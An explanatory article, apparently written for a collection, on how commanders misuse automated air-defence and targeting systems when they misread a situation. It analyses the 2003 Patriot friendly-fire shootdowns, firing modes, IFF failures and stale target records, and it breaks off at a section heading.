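# How Commanders Misuse Autonomous and Networked Weapons When They Misread the Situation

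## What a commander must know, and what counts as misuse

Armed forces have automated many parts of fighting. Radars track aircraft without an operator steering them, computers rank threats, missiles guide themselves, and radio networks share the results between ships, aircraft and command posts almost immediately. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can fire on their own while a person supervises. These systems protect bases and vehicles against attacks too fast for a person to respond to.

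People still decide where an autonomous or networked weapon goes, what it may do by itself and when to stop it. They base these decisions on their beliefs about the situation, which are sometimes wrong. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they took for a fighter. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US crews of the Patriot air defence missile shot down a British and an American jet. Cases like these raise the problem of misuse, which means using a system in a place, mode or manner that the real situation does not warrant, without intending the result. A mode is a setting that determines what the system does by itself and what its operators must do.

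### Perceiving, understanding, projecting

A commander needs what is usually called situational awareness. In 1995 Mica Endsley, an engineer who had worked on aircraft cockpits, divided it into three levels: perceiving what is present, comprehending what it means, and projecting what it will do next.

Suppose a warship patrolling a strait detects an unknown aircraft on radar 56 nautical miles away, flying straight at the ship at 420 knots, or seven nautical miles a minute. If it holds its course and speed, it will be overhead in eight minutes.

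At the first level, perception, the radar operator has to take in the aircraft's distance, course, speed and height, and notice that it has not answered the ship's coded radio question. An error at this level is a wrong or missing fact. For example, the operator might check the height twice, misread the second figure and report that a climbing aircraft is descending. Every later step may then be reasoned correctly but still be based on a false number.

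At the level of comprehension, a commander must understand what the facts mean together. Suppose the facts are all correct this time. The aircraft is climbing at a steady speed along a published airway, a few minutes after a scheduled departure, so it is most likely an airliner. But it has not replied to identification friend or foe (IFF), a system of coded radio questions and replies by which friendly aircraft identify themselves. The officer in charge has all these facts but fixes on the missing reply and wrongly concludes that the aircraft is hostile. An IFF reply can confirm that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply does not prove that it is hostile, since an airliner has no military code to send.

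Projection can fail even when the officer gets both earlier levels right. Suppose the officer correctly judges that the aircraft is probably civilian. The airway turns 45 degrees at a point 28 miles from the ship, which the aircraft will reach in four minutes. If it follows the airway, it will never come closer than about 20 miles. An officer who assumes it will stay on its present course expects it overhead in eight minutes, starts to doubt that it is civilian, and prepares to fire before then.

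The levels are useful in practice because different errors need different remedies. A clearer height display would prevent the misreading, but it would not help an officer who has never seen a chart of the airway. Endsley classified errors by level. Perception errors occur when information is missing or hard to detect, or when a person overlooks, misreads or forgets it. Comprehension errors occur when a person lacks a good mental model (a working idea of how the parts of the situation fit together), uses the wrong model, or relies too much on default assumptions. Projection errors occur when a person has a poor model of how events develop or extends present trends too far.

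The levels do not always occur in order. An officer who already expects an attack looks for signs of one, so a wrong understanding can produce a wrong perception. A commander can also read a situation correctly and still choose badly, or misread it and be lucky. Some researchers dispute whether "lost awareness" explains an accident or only names it, but the scheme works well enough for sorting errors.

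### The world, the machine and other people

Endsley's levels describe how an understanding of a situation goes wrong. Commanders also need to know what their understanding can be wrong about, and with automated and networked weapons this includes more than the outside world.

The officer must know the state of the ship's own weapon system as well as the aircraft, the airway and the weather. The officer may believe that the missile system will wait for approval before firing, when the previous watch switched it to fire automatically and nobody mentioned the change. All three levels apply again: the officer has to notice the mode indicator, know what the mode permits, and foresee what the system will do when the aircraft crosses a set range. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, requires displays that give operators transparent feedback on system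 status, and periodic reviews of training so that operators and commanders understand what a system's autonomy can and cannot do under realistic conditions.

A commander must also know what other people know and are doing. A second warship may already have spoken to the pilot by radio. If its captain assumes that everyone heard the exchange, and the first ship's officer assumes that nobody has made contact, both know where the aircraft is but are wrong about what the other knows or has done.

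Armies have long had procedures against this kind of error. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, describe two. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent in their own words, so that misunderstandings surface before anyone moves. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they plan to carry out the mission, including routes, timings and coordination with neighbouring units. To show what can happen without these briefings, Madison and colleagues cite the battle of Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, where units relied on radio instead of briefing face to face, and an American A-10 attack aircraft struck a Marine unit. This was fratricide, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. Their short account does not weigh the other causes. The A-10 is a piloted aircraft, so such an error can happen without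 an automatic firing mode.

### Consent, veto and machines that act alone

An officer who runs an automatic missile system does little of the aiming or tracking. The officer's job is supervisory control, which Sheridan and Hennessy define in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes in systems that otherwise run automatically. Sheridan's *Automation* splits this job into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience.

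On the warship, planning means deciding where to patrol and what the missile system should defend against. Programming means choosing the system's mode, the sector it covers, and the speeds and heights that mark a target as a threat. Both happen before the aircraft appears. The commander then has eight minutes to monitor, diagnose and intervene, or a few seconds if the contact is a missile. Commanders therefore exercise much of their control hours earlier, when they choose settings based on a forecast of the day's events.

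How much remains to be done in those minutes depends on the mode. Scharre and Horowitz give the common names for three modes. With a human "in the loop", the machine performs a task, then waits for human input. With a human "on the loop", it continues by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. With a human "out of the loop", it continues and nobody can step in. If the operator does nothing, the machine waits in the first mode and continues in the other two.

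| Arrangement | Common name | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for consent | In the loop | The weapon holds fire, and a real attack may get through |
| Acts unless vetoed | On the loop | The weapon fires, even at a misidentified airliner |
| Acts alone | Out of the loop | The outcome is the same as if the operator had tried to act |

A lapse of attention can leave the ship undefended in one mode and lead it to shoot down an airliner in another. An officer who is wrong about the mode will also be wrong about which of these dangers they risk if they don't respond.

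These labels describe individual functions better than whole machines. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a car may drive itself while a person still picks the destination, and that an attack likewise consists of many tasks, including finding, tracking, identifying and selecting a target, timing the shot, and homing in. They also distinguish autonomy from sophistication. A mine is very simple, but once it is armed, people are entirely out of the loop.

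An officer's consent to an attack may not cover the target the weapon hits. The US Department of Defense directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it will engage only targets that an operator has selected, and it includes homing missiles that lock on after launch. Such a missile flies towards the target's expected position and then switches on its seeker. The operator's choice holds only if nothing else is in the seeker's field of view at that moment, and the directive leaves this to tactics and procedures. If a fishing boat has drifted into the area since launch, the missile may lock on to it instead of the target the officer approved. The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action, even if an operator can override it. Legal definitions differ between states and organisations, and *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz,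 2025) notes that US policy does not require a human in the loop.

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the whole image of a loop suits simple, linear systems and has outlived its usefulness as systems have grown more complex. He argues that finding a place for a person in or on the loop offers reassurance that someone will be accountable. The objection is strong for networked systems, in which sensors, weapons and command posts act on data they pass to one another. The officer who presses the consent button on one ship may be approving a target identity assigned on another ship by software or by someone the officer doesn't know. Madison and colleagues report a relevant premise from the debate on meaningful human control, that pressing a button because a computer indicates it, without clearly understanding why, is not an acceptable level of control. The three arrangements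 remain useful for the narrower purpose of predicting what a given machine will do next.

### From an echo to a shared picture

The officer sees a symbol on the display with a few figures beside it. Several steps lie between that symbol and the aircraft, and each can introduce an error.

The radar sends out a pulse and receives an echo, which gives a direction and a distance at one instant. When later echoes appear where a moving aircraft should be, the system links them into a track, its record of one detected object. It calculates the aircraft's course and speed from the change in position. The track can break if the aircraft flies behind a mountain, or so close to another aircraft that the radar cannot separate them. When a distinct echo returns, the radar alone cannot show which airfield the aircraft came from.

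Operators or software then assign the track an identity based on the available evidence, such as an IFF reply, the flight path, radio and radar emissions, or a sighting by another pilot. Link 16, a radio network that many Western forces use, has labels for neutral and suspect tracks as well as friendly and hostile ones. The ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), a guide for all the US services, covers situations that can hinder even Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF then in use. A track's identity is therefore a judgment, and its symbol looks the same whether the evidence was strong or weak.

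The track then travels over a data link, a radio network on which units exchange tracks and orders automatically. Northrop Grumman's *Understanding Voice+Data Link Networking*, a manufacturer's guidebook, describes these links as spreading information from radar, sonar, IFF, electronic listening, visual observation and units' reports about themselves. In the Battle of Britain, people passed the same kind of information by voice. According to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the links carry processed track reports in near-real time, and a report's accuracy depends on the sensor that produced it. A ship with an excellent radar can therefore display another unit's inaccurate measurement.

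Two ships often detect the same aircraft, and the network should show it only once. Software compares the track from each ship to decide whether both describe one object, a step called correlation, and reporting rules determine which ship sends the position to everyone else. If the software fails to match the two tracks, one airliner appears as two aircraft. If it wrongly merges the tracks of different aircraft, one of them disappears from the display or takes on the other's identity.

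Units that rely on a shared picture, a combined display of tracks and identities, may not all have the same information. Wood, Garza and colleagues (2022), in *Common Message Sets Across Data Links*, note that operators can move track data by hand from one kind of link to another, and that a track may lose most of its properties in the transfer, including detail that a weapon needs. Two commanders can then look at the same symbol with different information behind it, each believing that the other has the same information.

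### Misuse and its neighbours

Misuse depends on the facts and on the commander's intention, under the definition given at the start. The facts determine whether the situation warranted that place, mode or manner of use, whatever the commander believed. A careful officer with bad information can therefore misuse a weapon without being to blame.

Following the manual does not rule out misuse. The Department of Defense requires combatant commanders, who direct US operations across a region or field of activity, to use these systems consistently with their design, testing, operator training and doctrine. The rule is sensible, and misuse often begins when someone breaks it. But a crew can follow every page of a manual written for the open ocean and still have the system in the wrong mode in a strait where many airliners fly overhead.

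"Misuse" has an older and narrower sense in the study of automation. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted people's dealings with automation into four kinds. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever the machine does not do.

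False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore the base rate, meaning how often the dangerous condition occurs. Suppose one contact in 1,000 is hostile, and an alarm catches 99 percent of hostile contacts but also sounds for 2 percent of harmless ones. The crew will hear about 21 alarms per 1,000 contacts, and only about one will be real. A crew that learns from this experience to ignore the alarm will probably also ignore it when the contact is hostile.

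Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, stress that misuse in this older sense is inadvertent, because people don't realise they are violating the assumptions on which the automation depends. The broader definition keeps that feature but drops the requirement of excessive trust. A commander who knows exactly how reliable a missile battery is, but places it beneath an air corridor without knowing that the corridor opened that morning, has misused it. Disuse can also end in misuse, if a crew switches off a working identification aid after too many false alarms and then fires by hand at a friendly aircraft. Abuse happens earlier, in a design office or a headquarters, and Parasuraman and Riley observe that it can promote both misuse and disuse.

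The Department of Defense uses broader categories. Its term "unintended engagement" covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. The term describes an outcome, and misuse is only one possible cause. The Department's definition of "failure" lists human error alongside malfunction, software faults, jamming, decoys and unforeseen battlefield situations. This grouping makes sense for engineers who must reduce the total risk, but anyone who wants to prevent the next case has to separate the causes, because new software will not correct a commander's mistaken idea of where the airliners fly.

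A system malfunctions when it fails to do what its designers built it to do. The distinction between malfunction and misuse becomes less clear when people keep relying on a broken system. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew failed to intervene while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Continuing to steer by the system was misuse, because the ship's real position no longer warranted relying on it.

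Enemy deception creates false beliefs, which can lead a commander to misuse a weapon. Suppose a raid mixes cheap decoy drones with real missiles, and a battery in automatic mode fires half its interceptors at the decoys. The enemy has succeeded in wasting interceptors, but the commander used the battery properly because the real missiles warranted automatic fire. If the raid had contained only decoys, the same setting would have been misuse induced by the enemy, whether or not the crew could have known.

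Intention separates misuse from a deliberate unlawful attack, in which the attacker knows what the target is and means to strike it. The American bombing of a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 is close to that boundary. Madison and colleagues report that the attack killed 42 people, and that US forces mistook the hospital for a Taliban target after inadequate intelligence and poor communication. On that account, the attack was misuse because US forces did not intend to hit a hospital. But a mistaken attack can still be unlawful. US forces also failed to identify the target positively before striking and did not follow the rules of engagement correctly, and Madison and colleagues call the attack a severe breach of international humanitarian law.

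## Choosing where to use an automated weapon and in which mode

A commander chooses an air defence weapon's position and mode based on what they expect to be in the sky. In 2003, those expectations were wrong for the US Army's Patriot missile, whose automatic mode came from a weapon designed for different air traffic and threats.

### A firing mode from another war

The Army briefly deployed Safeguard, the first operational US defence against ballistic missiles, in the 1970s. It was designed to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Once someone gave permission to engage, the computer largely controlled the battle. No friendly aircraft fly at that height, and wasting an interceptor would have mattered very little compared with missing a warhead.

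John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he reports that engineers adapted its automatic firing logic from Safeguard's. Patriot covers lower airspace than Safeguard did, and friendly aircraft fly there among the targets. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies and ranks threats, and an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, it fires at whatever meets the set criteria unless an operator stops it. Hawley objects that the automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, giving crews few chances to influence what it engages. He also calls its logic brittle, meaning it handles unusual or ambiguous cases unreliably.

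When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. Crews switched to automatic in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to control each step of an interception. The choice made sense for that target. Hawley heard anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none ended in a shootdown, and the Army came home confident. By 2002, official Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024).

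### The Tornado

According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq were assigned to stop ballistic missiles but not aircraft. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) is the official British account of an accident on 23 March 2003 (22 March GMT). At 2:48 a.m. local time, the Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, and its pilot was following the published speed and height for returning aircraft. As the descent began, the Tornado's flight path matched the criteria Patriot's software used to recognise an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, not just the known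 threat from Iraq.

The Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile on their display, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and received no reply. The contact now met all the criteria, so they launched. It was an aircraft, and both airmen aboard died instantly.

The relevant IFF codes used by coalition aircraft were the encrypted Mode 4 and the unencrypted Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado's did not respond, most likely because its power supply had failed. The cockpit did not display every failure of that kind, so the airmen had no reason to follow the procedures for flying without IFF. The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The British board of inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although a power failure might also have disabled the Tornado's Mode 1 replies.

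The battery was also largely isolated because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and they had no data link or wider picture of the traffic around them. The board thought this isolation might also explain the missing codes. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, points out that the battery depended on a single source of identification, which failed.

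The crew had about one minute to act according to the Ministry of Defence, but less than ten seconds according to Hawley (2007) in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. Neither says when that time began. In a minute, the crew might have asked the neighbouring battery about the contact or watched it, and the British board judged that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. In ten seconds, they could do little more than accept or reject the symbol, and they had been trained to engage early and trust the system.

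*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. According to the British account, the crew launched the missile themselves. Kahn and colleagues also write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the wrong target. Requiring the crew's consent gives little protection if they have no independent reason to refuse.

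### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley says they improvised one by leaving batteries in automatic mode against ballistic missiles but having crews put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 past Karbala in central Iraq, back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference had produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the battalion's command post told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, but either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired a PAC-3 interceptor, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the expected target.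 There was no missile there, and the seeker found White's aircraft instead.

Because of the improvised safeguard, an order to get ready had the same effect as an order to fire. The commanders had added a manual step to an automatic process without making sure that everyone who gave orders understood how the two worked together.

Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), emphasises other factors. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery reached the same conclusion and judged that it was itself the target. Each report increased confidence in the others, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

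The accounts disagree on whether the radars were tracking the jet or a target that did not exist, and on whether the command centre meant to fire. Central Command's summary did not explain how the operators mistook a jet for a much faster missile, but Hawley, who led the Army Research Laboratory's review and studied the inquiry documents, offers an explanation. In either account, the agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed, because two radars running the same software in the same conditions can make the same mistake.

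The crews had seen false tracks before. In an account recorded in the AI Incident Database, Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battery, described operators wondering whether the missiles on their screens were real. Riggs was also present when a US F-16 pilot, warned that a radar had targeted the aircraft, assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired at the battery.

### What the reviews blamed

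The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. Air defence units also lacked a common understanding of the situation. Planners tended to assume that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and radar aircraft routinely exchanged and matched their tracks, but these systems lacked the links and software to do so. Finally, Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks, but the war involved nine ballistic missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition sorties.

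In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the air defence centre at Fort Bliss, requested an Army Research Laboratory study of how the Army had come to operate Patriot in this way. Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed specialists and watched crews train. They traced the shootdowns to "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate functions, and users adopt them, without due regard for the effect on human performance. Parasuraman and Riley had earlier called this fault "abuse".

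Patriot's designers left the operators to handle whatever the software could not. Nobody worked out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but nobody incorporated this finding into operator training or tactical procedures. The Army assumed that crews would catch the errors and never tested that assumption.

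Patriot crews became less able to catch the system's errors after the 1991 war, when the Army cut training and put less experienced people at the consoles. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised a programme of rote drills and said that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) defines positive human control as a firing decision that comes from conscious problem solving. Rote drills taught crews to carry out the engagement sequence quickly and correctly, but did little to prepare them to question a track or make that kind of decision.

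Because this was a review of only two events, it cannot measure how much each cause contributed. Hawley had also warned the Army against automatic mode in 1992, so the conclusions supported a position he already held. But the Defense Science Board, which had its own panel and briefings, also called for more operator control and for training with confusing scenarios and surprises. A 2006 Army test of new Patriot software also supports the diagnosis. The software was meant to correct the problems of 2003, but Hawley's team still saw mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, too often.

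### Two errors, two very different rates

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the 2003 campaign, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The two mistakes made up 18 percent of engagements. Coalition aircraft flew roughly 41,000 sorties, so there was about one mistake per 20,500 sorties.

No crew could have noticed an error rate that low from its own experience. If the errors occurred at random, a crew that watched 1,000 friendly flights would have had a 95 percent chance of seeing no errors, and its trust in the system would have seemed justified.

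The share of mistaken shots was high because there were so few valid targets. The table also applies the 2003 error rate to two hypothetical airspaces, and assumes that Patriot engages every hostile missile.

| Sky | Hostile missiles | Friendly sorties | Expected mistaken engagements | Mistaken share of engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 9 | 41,000 | 2 | 18% |
| Mixed campaign (invented) | 100 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
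| Massed missile raid (invented) | 500 | 400 | 0.02 | 0.004% |

In the massed raid, the same software with the same flaws makes about one mistake in 25,000 engagements. Requiring human consent for every shot there could let missiles through, and the commander would be misusing the system by automating too little. Hawley accepts that near-autonomous operation is necessary against large numbers of ballistic missiles, and warns that operators who supervise too closely may be overwhelmed.

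To bring the mistaken share in Iraq below 1 percent through better software alone, engineers would have had to cut the error rate about 22-fold, to roughly 1 in 450,000 sorties.

These rates are rough because they rest on only two events, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 170,000 sorties to 1 in 5,700. The calculation also wrongly treats every sortie as an equal and independent chance of error. Many flights never came near a Patriot battery, so the danger to those that did was greater than the average. Others passed several batteries. If all of the roughly 60 fire units had observed every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million chances for a mistake, and the Defense Science Board puts the number of possible observations in the millions. Errors also cluster, because a faulty transponder stays faulty for the whole flight and a loose set of criteria affects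 every battery that uses it.

### How strong the evidence must be

A commander can turn these proportions into a rule for firing. Let p be the probability that a contact is hostile, given everything known about it. If the crew fires, the expected loss is (1 − p) times the loss from hitting a friend. If it holds fire, the expected loss is p times the loss from letting an attacker through. Firing is better when p / (1 − p) is greater than the loss from hitting a friend divided by the loss from letting an attacker through.

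By Bayes's rule, p / (1 − p) equals the ratio of hostile to friendly contacts in that sky, multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Strength here means how many times likelier the evidence would be from a hostile contact than from a friendly one. The crew should therefore fire only if:

**strength of evidence > (cost of a false shot / cost of a miss) × (friendly contacts / hostile contacts)**

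In Iraq in 2003 there were 41,000 friendly contacts and 9 hostile ones, a ratio of about 4,600 to 1. If the two errors were equally bad, firing was justified only when the evidence favoured hostile by more than 4,600 to 1. If a miss was ten times worse, the threshold was about 460. In the massed raid, the threshold would be 0.8 if the errors were equally bad and 0.08 if a miss was ten times worse. A threshold below 1 means that firing is justified even when the evidence leans slightly towards friendly.

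Invented figures illustrate how hard the 2003 threshold was to meet. Suppose hostile missiles never answer an IFF query and one friendly aircraft in 50 also fails to answer. A failure to answer is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. Suppose also that the flight path fits the missile criteria for 95 percent of missiles and 1 percent of friendly aircraft, a ratio of 95 to 1. If the two clues are independent, together they favour hostile by 4,750 to 1, just over the threshold that applies when both kinds of error are equally harmful.

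Patriot's software already used the missing IFF reply to classify a contact as an anti-radiation missile. A crew that sees the missile symbol, queries the aircraft and treats its silence as further confirmation has counted the missing reply twice, and believes the odds that the contact is a missile have risen by a factor of 237,500. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw the symbol, sent a query and got no reply, which made this error easy to make.

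The ratio also depends on which contacts are counted. All nine missiles that Patriot engaged were ballistic, so they are little guide to how often a symbol for an anti-radiation missile would be right. If Iraq fired fewer than nine anti-radiation missiles, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed even stronger evidence. For ballistic missiles, the hostile count should arguably be higher. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a Central Command spokesperson as saying that Patriot units held fire on six more Iraqi missiles because of where they would land. Including those six lowers the ratio to about 2,700.

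The ratio is also much clearer afterwards. Before the invasion, nobody knew how many missiles Iraq would fire, and coalition planners worried about chemical warheads. A commander who thought a miss was 100 times worse than a false shot would have set the threshold at about 46, and automatic fire would have looked much more reasonable. The commander could have revised the forecast as the days passed and few missiles came.

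The formula leaves out the option of waiting, which is valuable when a few more seconds would bring better evidence. It also underestimates the harm of a false shot if it counts only the loss of the aircraft and its crew. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence. Every shot then needed specific permission, and a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get it. Hawley judges that this took Patriot out of the fight. The coalition suffered no harm from the restriction because no more missiles came.

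### Patriot and Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis combat system, which Kahn and colleagues compare with Patriot, does a similar job on warships and can also fire without human input. Aegis crews set its automation through separate rules, which the Navy calls doctrines. One sends IFF queries automatically within a chosen area, another assigns identities, another removes tracks that look like weather clutter, and another alerts the crew to threats that they must engage by hand. Only Auto-Special fires by itself, so a captain can automate the queries and keep the firing manual. Patriot crews can also choose between manual and automatic identification, and between semi-automatic and automatic engagement, but Hawley finds little room for control once automatic engagement is on.

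The services also differed in how they used these settings. The Army made automatic engagement the default and taught crews to trust it. On the Navy's Aegis ships, several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy manual warned that IFF equipment might well be faulty, but it also required crews to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came, which would have led them to treat the Tornado over Kuwait as an enemy too.

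Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army's organisation favoured the machine's decisions and the Navy's favoured human ones. That may explain what kind of mistake each made. The Patriot crews accepted a wrong classification, while the crew of the Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, misread correct data and shot down an airliner. These cases do not establish that Aegis is safer, because a handful of mistakes in different wars, with no count of the friendly aircraft each system tracked, cannot support a comparison of error rates. An Aegis ship also has a larger, permanent team and its own communications, whereas the Patriot battery that shot down a Tornado was waiting for its equipment. In December 2024, a month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison, the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18.

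The Army borrowed from the Navy's approach. The software it tested in 2006 came with a new battalion-level fire coordination centre, similar in concept to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. The centre was meant to move the firing decision from two people in a van to a larger team, provided that team could decide quickly enough.

### What the Army has changed

The clearest technical change is a setting called Weapon Safe, which replaced the practice of putting launchers on standby (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Under this setting, operators must explicitly consent to each engagement, so an order to make the launchers ready no longer releases a missile. The Army also increased oversight of its chain of firing decisions and accepted that the system can be wrong.

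Training changed less. Crews now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn to query the system about how it classified a track. But by 2017 the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, and it still routinely moved operators out of the job before they became proficient. Hawley's team had demonstrated what expert training might look like, with experienced instructors and repeated practice on hard cases. Units could afterwards get the extra training equipment, but the Army did not adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important. Tests of software upgrades still produced errors like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script. The Air Force still held the authority for any Patriot shot.

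Hawley's findings stop in 2017 and do not establish how crews train now. The 2026 war with Iran suggests that at least the problem of isolated units persists among allies. The Defense Daily commentary *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* describes national air defences that worked in parallel, each with its own picture of the sky. On 2 March 2026 three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait in an apparent friendly-fire incident as Iranian drones were reportedly entering the area. All six crew members survived. US officials at first attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, without saying whether the missiles came from the ground or from an aircraft. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relays later reporting that a Kuwaiti fighter may have fired them. Officials had not confirmed this, and on present evidence the incident is not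 a Patriot case.

### Questions to settle before enabling automatic fire

A commander who is considering an automatic mode should be able to answer these questions for the place and the hours in which it will be on:

- **What will fly here?** The forecast should give numbers of friendly and hostile contacts by type, and someone should revise it as the campaign goes on. The software's criteria should fit the missiles this enemy has.
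- **Where will friendly aircraft fly?** The planners of the Tornado's return route had not taken the Patriot batteries and their likely arcs of fire into account. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors.
- **What remains if IFF fails?** The battery needs the current codes and a second way to identify a contact. A British commander recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, since a check on the ground cannot reveal a later fault.
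- **Which order or switch will release a missile?** Everyone who can give an order should know the present mode and state the answer in the same words. A change of mode or launcher status needs the same care as an order to fire.
- **Can the crew still stop it?** Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case for not doing so. Hawley thought this unwarranted, because the board was judging with hindsight and the crew had done what the Army trained them to do. He also doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. An abort control is useful only if the crew can learn of the mistake in time.
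- **Has this crew practised with false tracks?** Certification on standard drills does not answer this.
- **When does the permission end?** If a raid justified automatic fire, the order should say who will switch it off when the raid is over, and what the battery may do if it loses contact with headquarters before then.

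## Checking that target information is current

The Patriot crews of 2003 had very little time to judge a moving contact. Commanders who plan strikes on buildings usually have much longer, but they depend on written records, which can go out of date when a building's use changes. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, US missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern town of Minab. US records still listed the building as part of a naval base.

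### From a database entry to a missile

US doctrine divides targeting into six phases, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike. Commanders set objectives. Staff then develop and rank targets, match weapons to them, obtain the commander's decision, plan and carry out the strikes, and assess the results. Most of the checking belongs in the second phase, when staff turn a database entry into a proposed target. The table follows one building through the process.

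| Step | What people do | How they could catch a stale entry |
|---|---|---|
| Database entry | Analysts record what the building is and where | Date each fact and re-examine old ones |
| Nomination | Targeting staff propose the building for a strike | Look at a recent image before using the entry |
| Vetting | Intelligence staff test the evidence behind the proposal | Compare the entry with every other source |
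| Civilian-harm review | Specialists map who lives, works or studies nearby | Find the building on public maps or a list of protected sites |
| Legal review | A military lawyer judges whether the target is lawful | Ask how old the evidence is |
| Approval | A commander accepts or rejects the target | Refuse a target whose evidence is too old |
| Strike | A crew launches the weapon | Little chance without fresh surveillance |
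| Damage assessment | Analysts study what the weapon hit | Too late for this building, but in time to correct similar entries |

Just Security notes that doctrine requires staff to use current data and consult all sources, rather than simply accept an entry they inherited. But formal vetting is optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting in the Los Angeles Times. Staff who are short of time can therefore skip the step that would show whether their data are current.

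Several later checks can all miss an outdated entry. A lawyer who reads that a building is a naval facility with no civilians inside will probably find the target lawful and the expected harm small. Just Security concludes that a legal review based on the old classification would not have exposed the error at Minab. The commander then sees a target that analysts, planners and a lawyer have all accepted. Their agreement is weak evidence because they all relied on the same entry, much like agreement between two Patriot batteries running the same software. The launch crew has even less chance to notice the error, because its Tomahawk cruise missile flies to coordinates that someone else chose.

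### The school and its record

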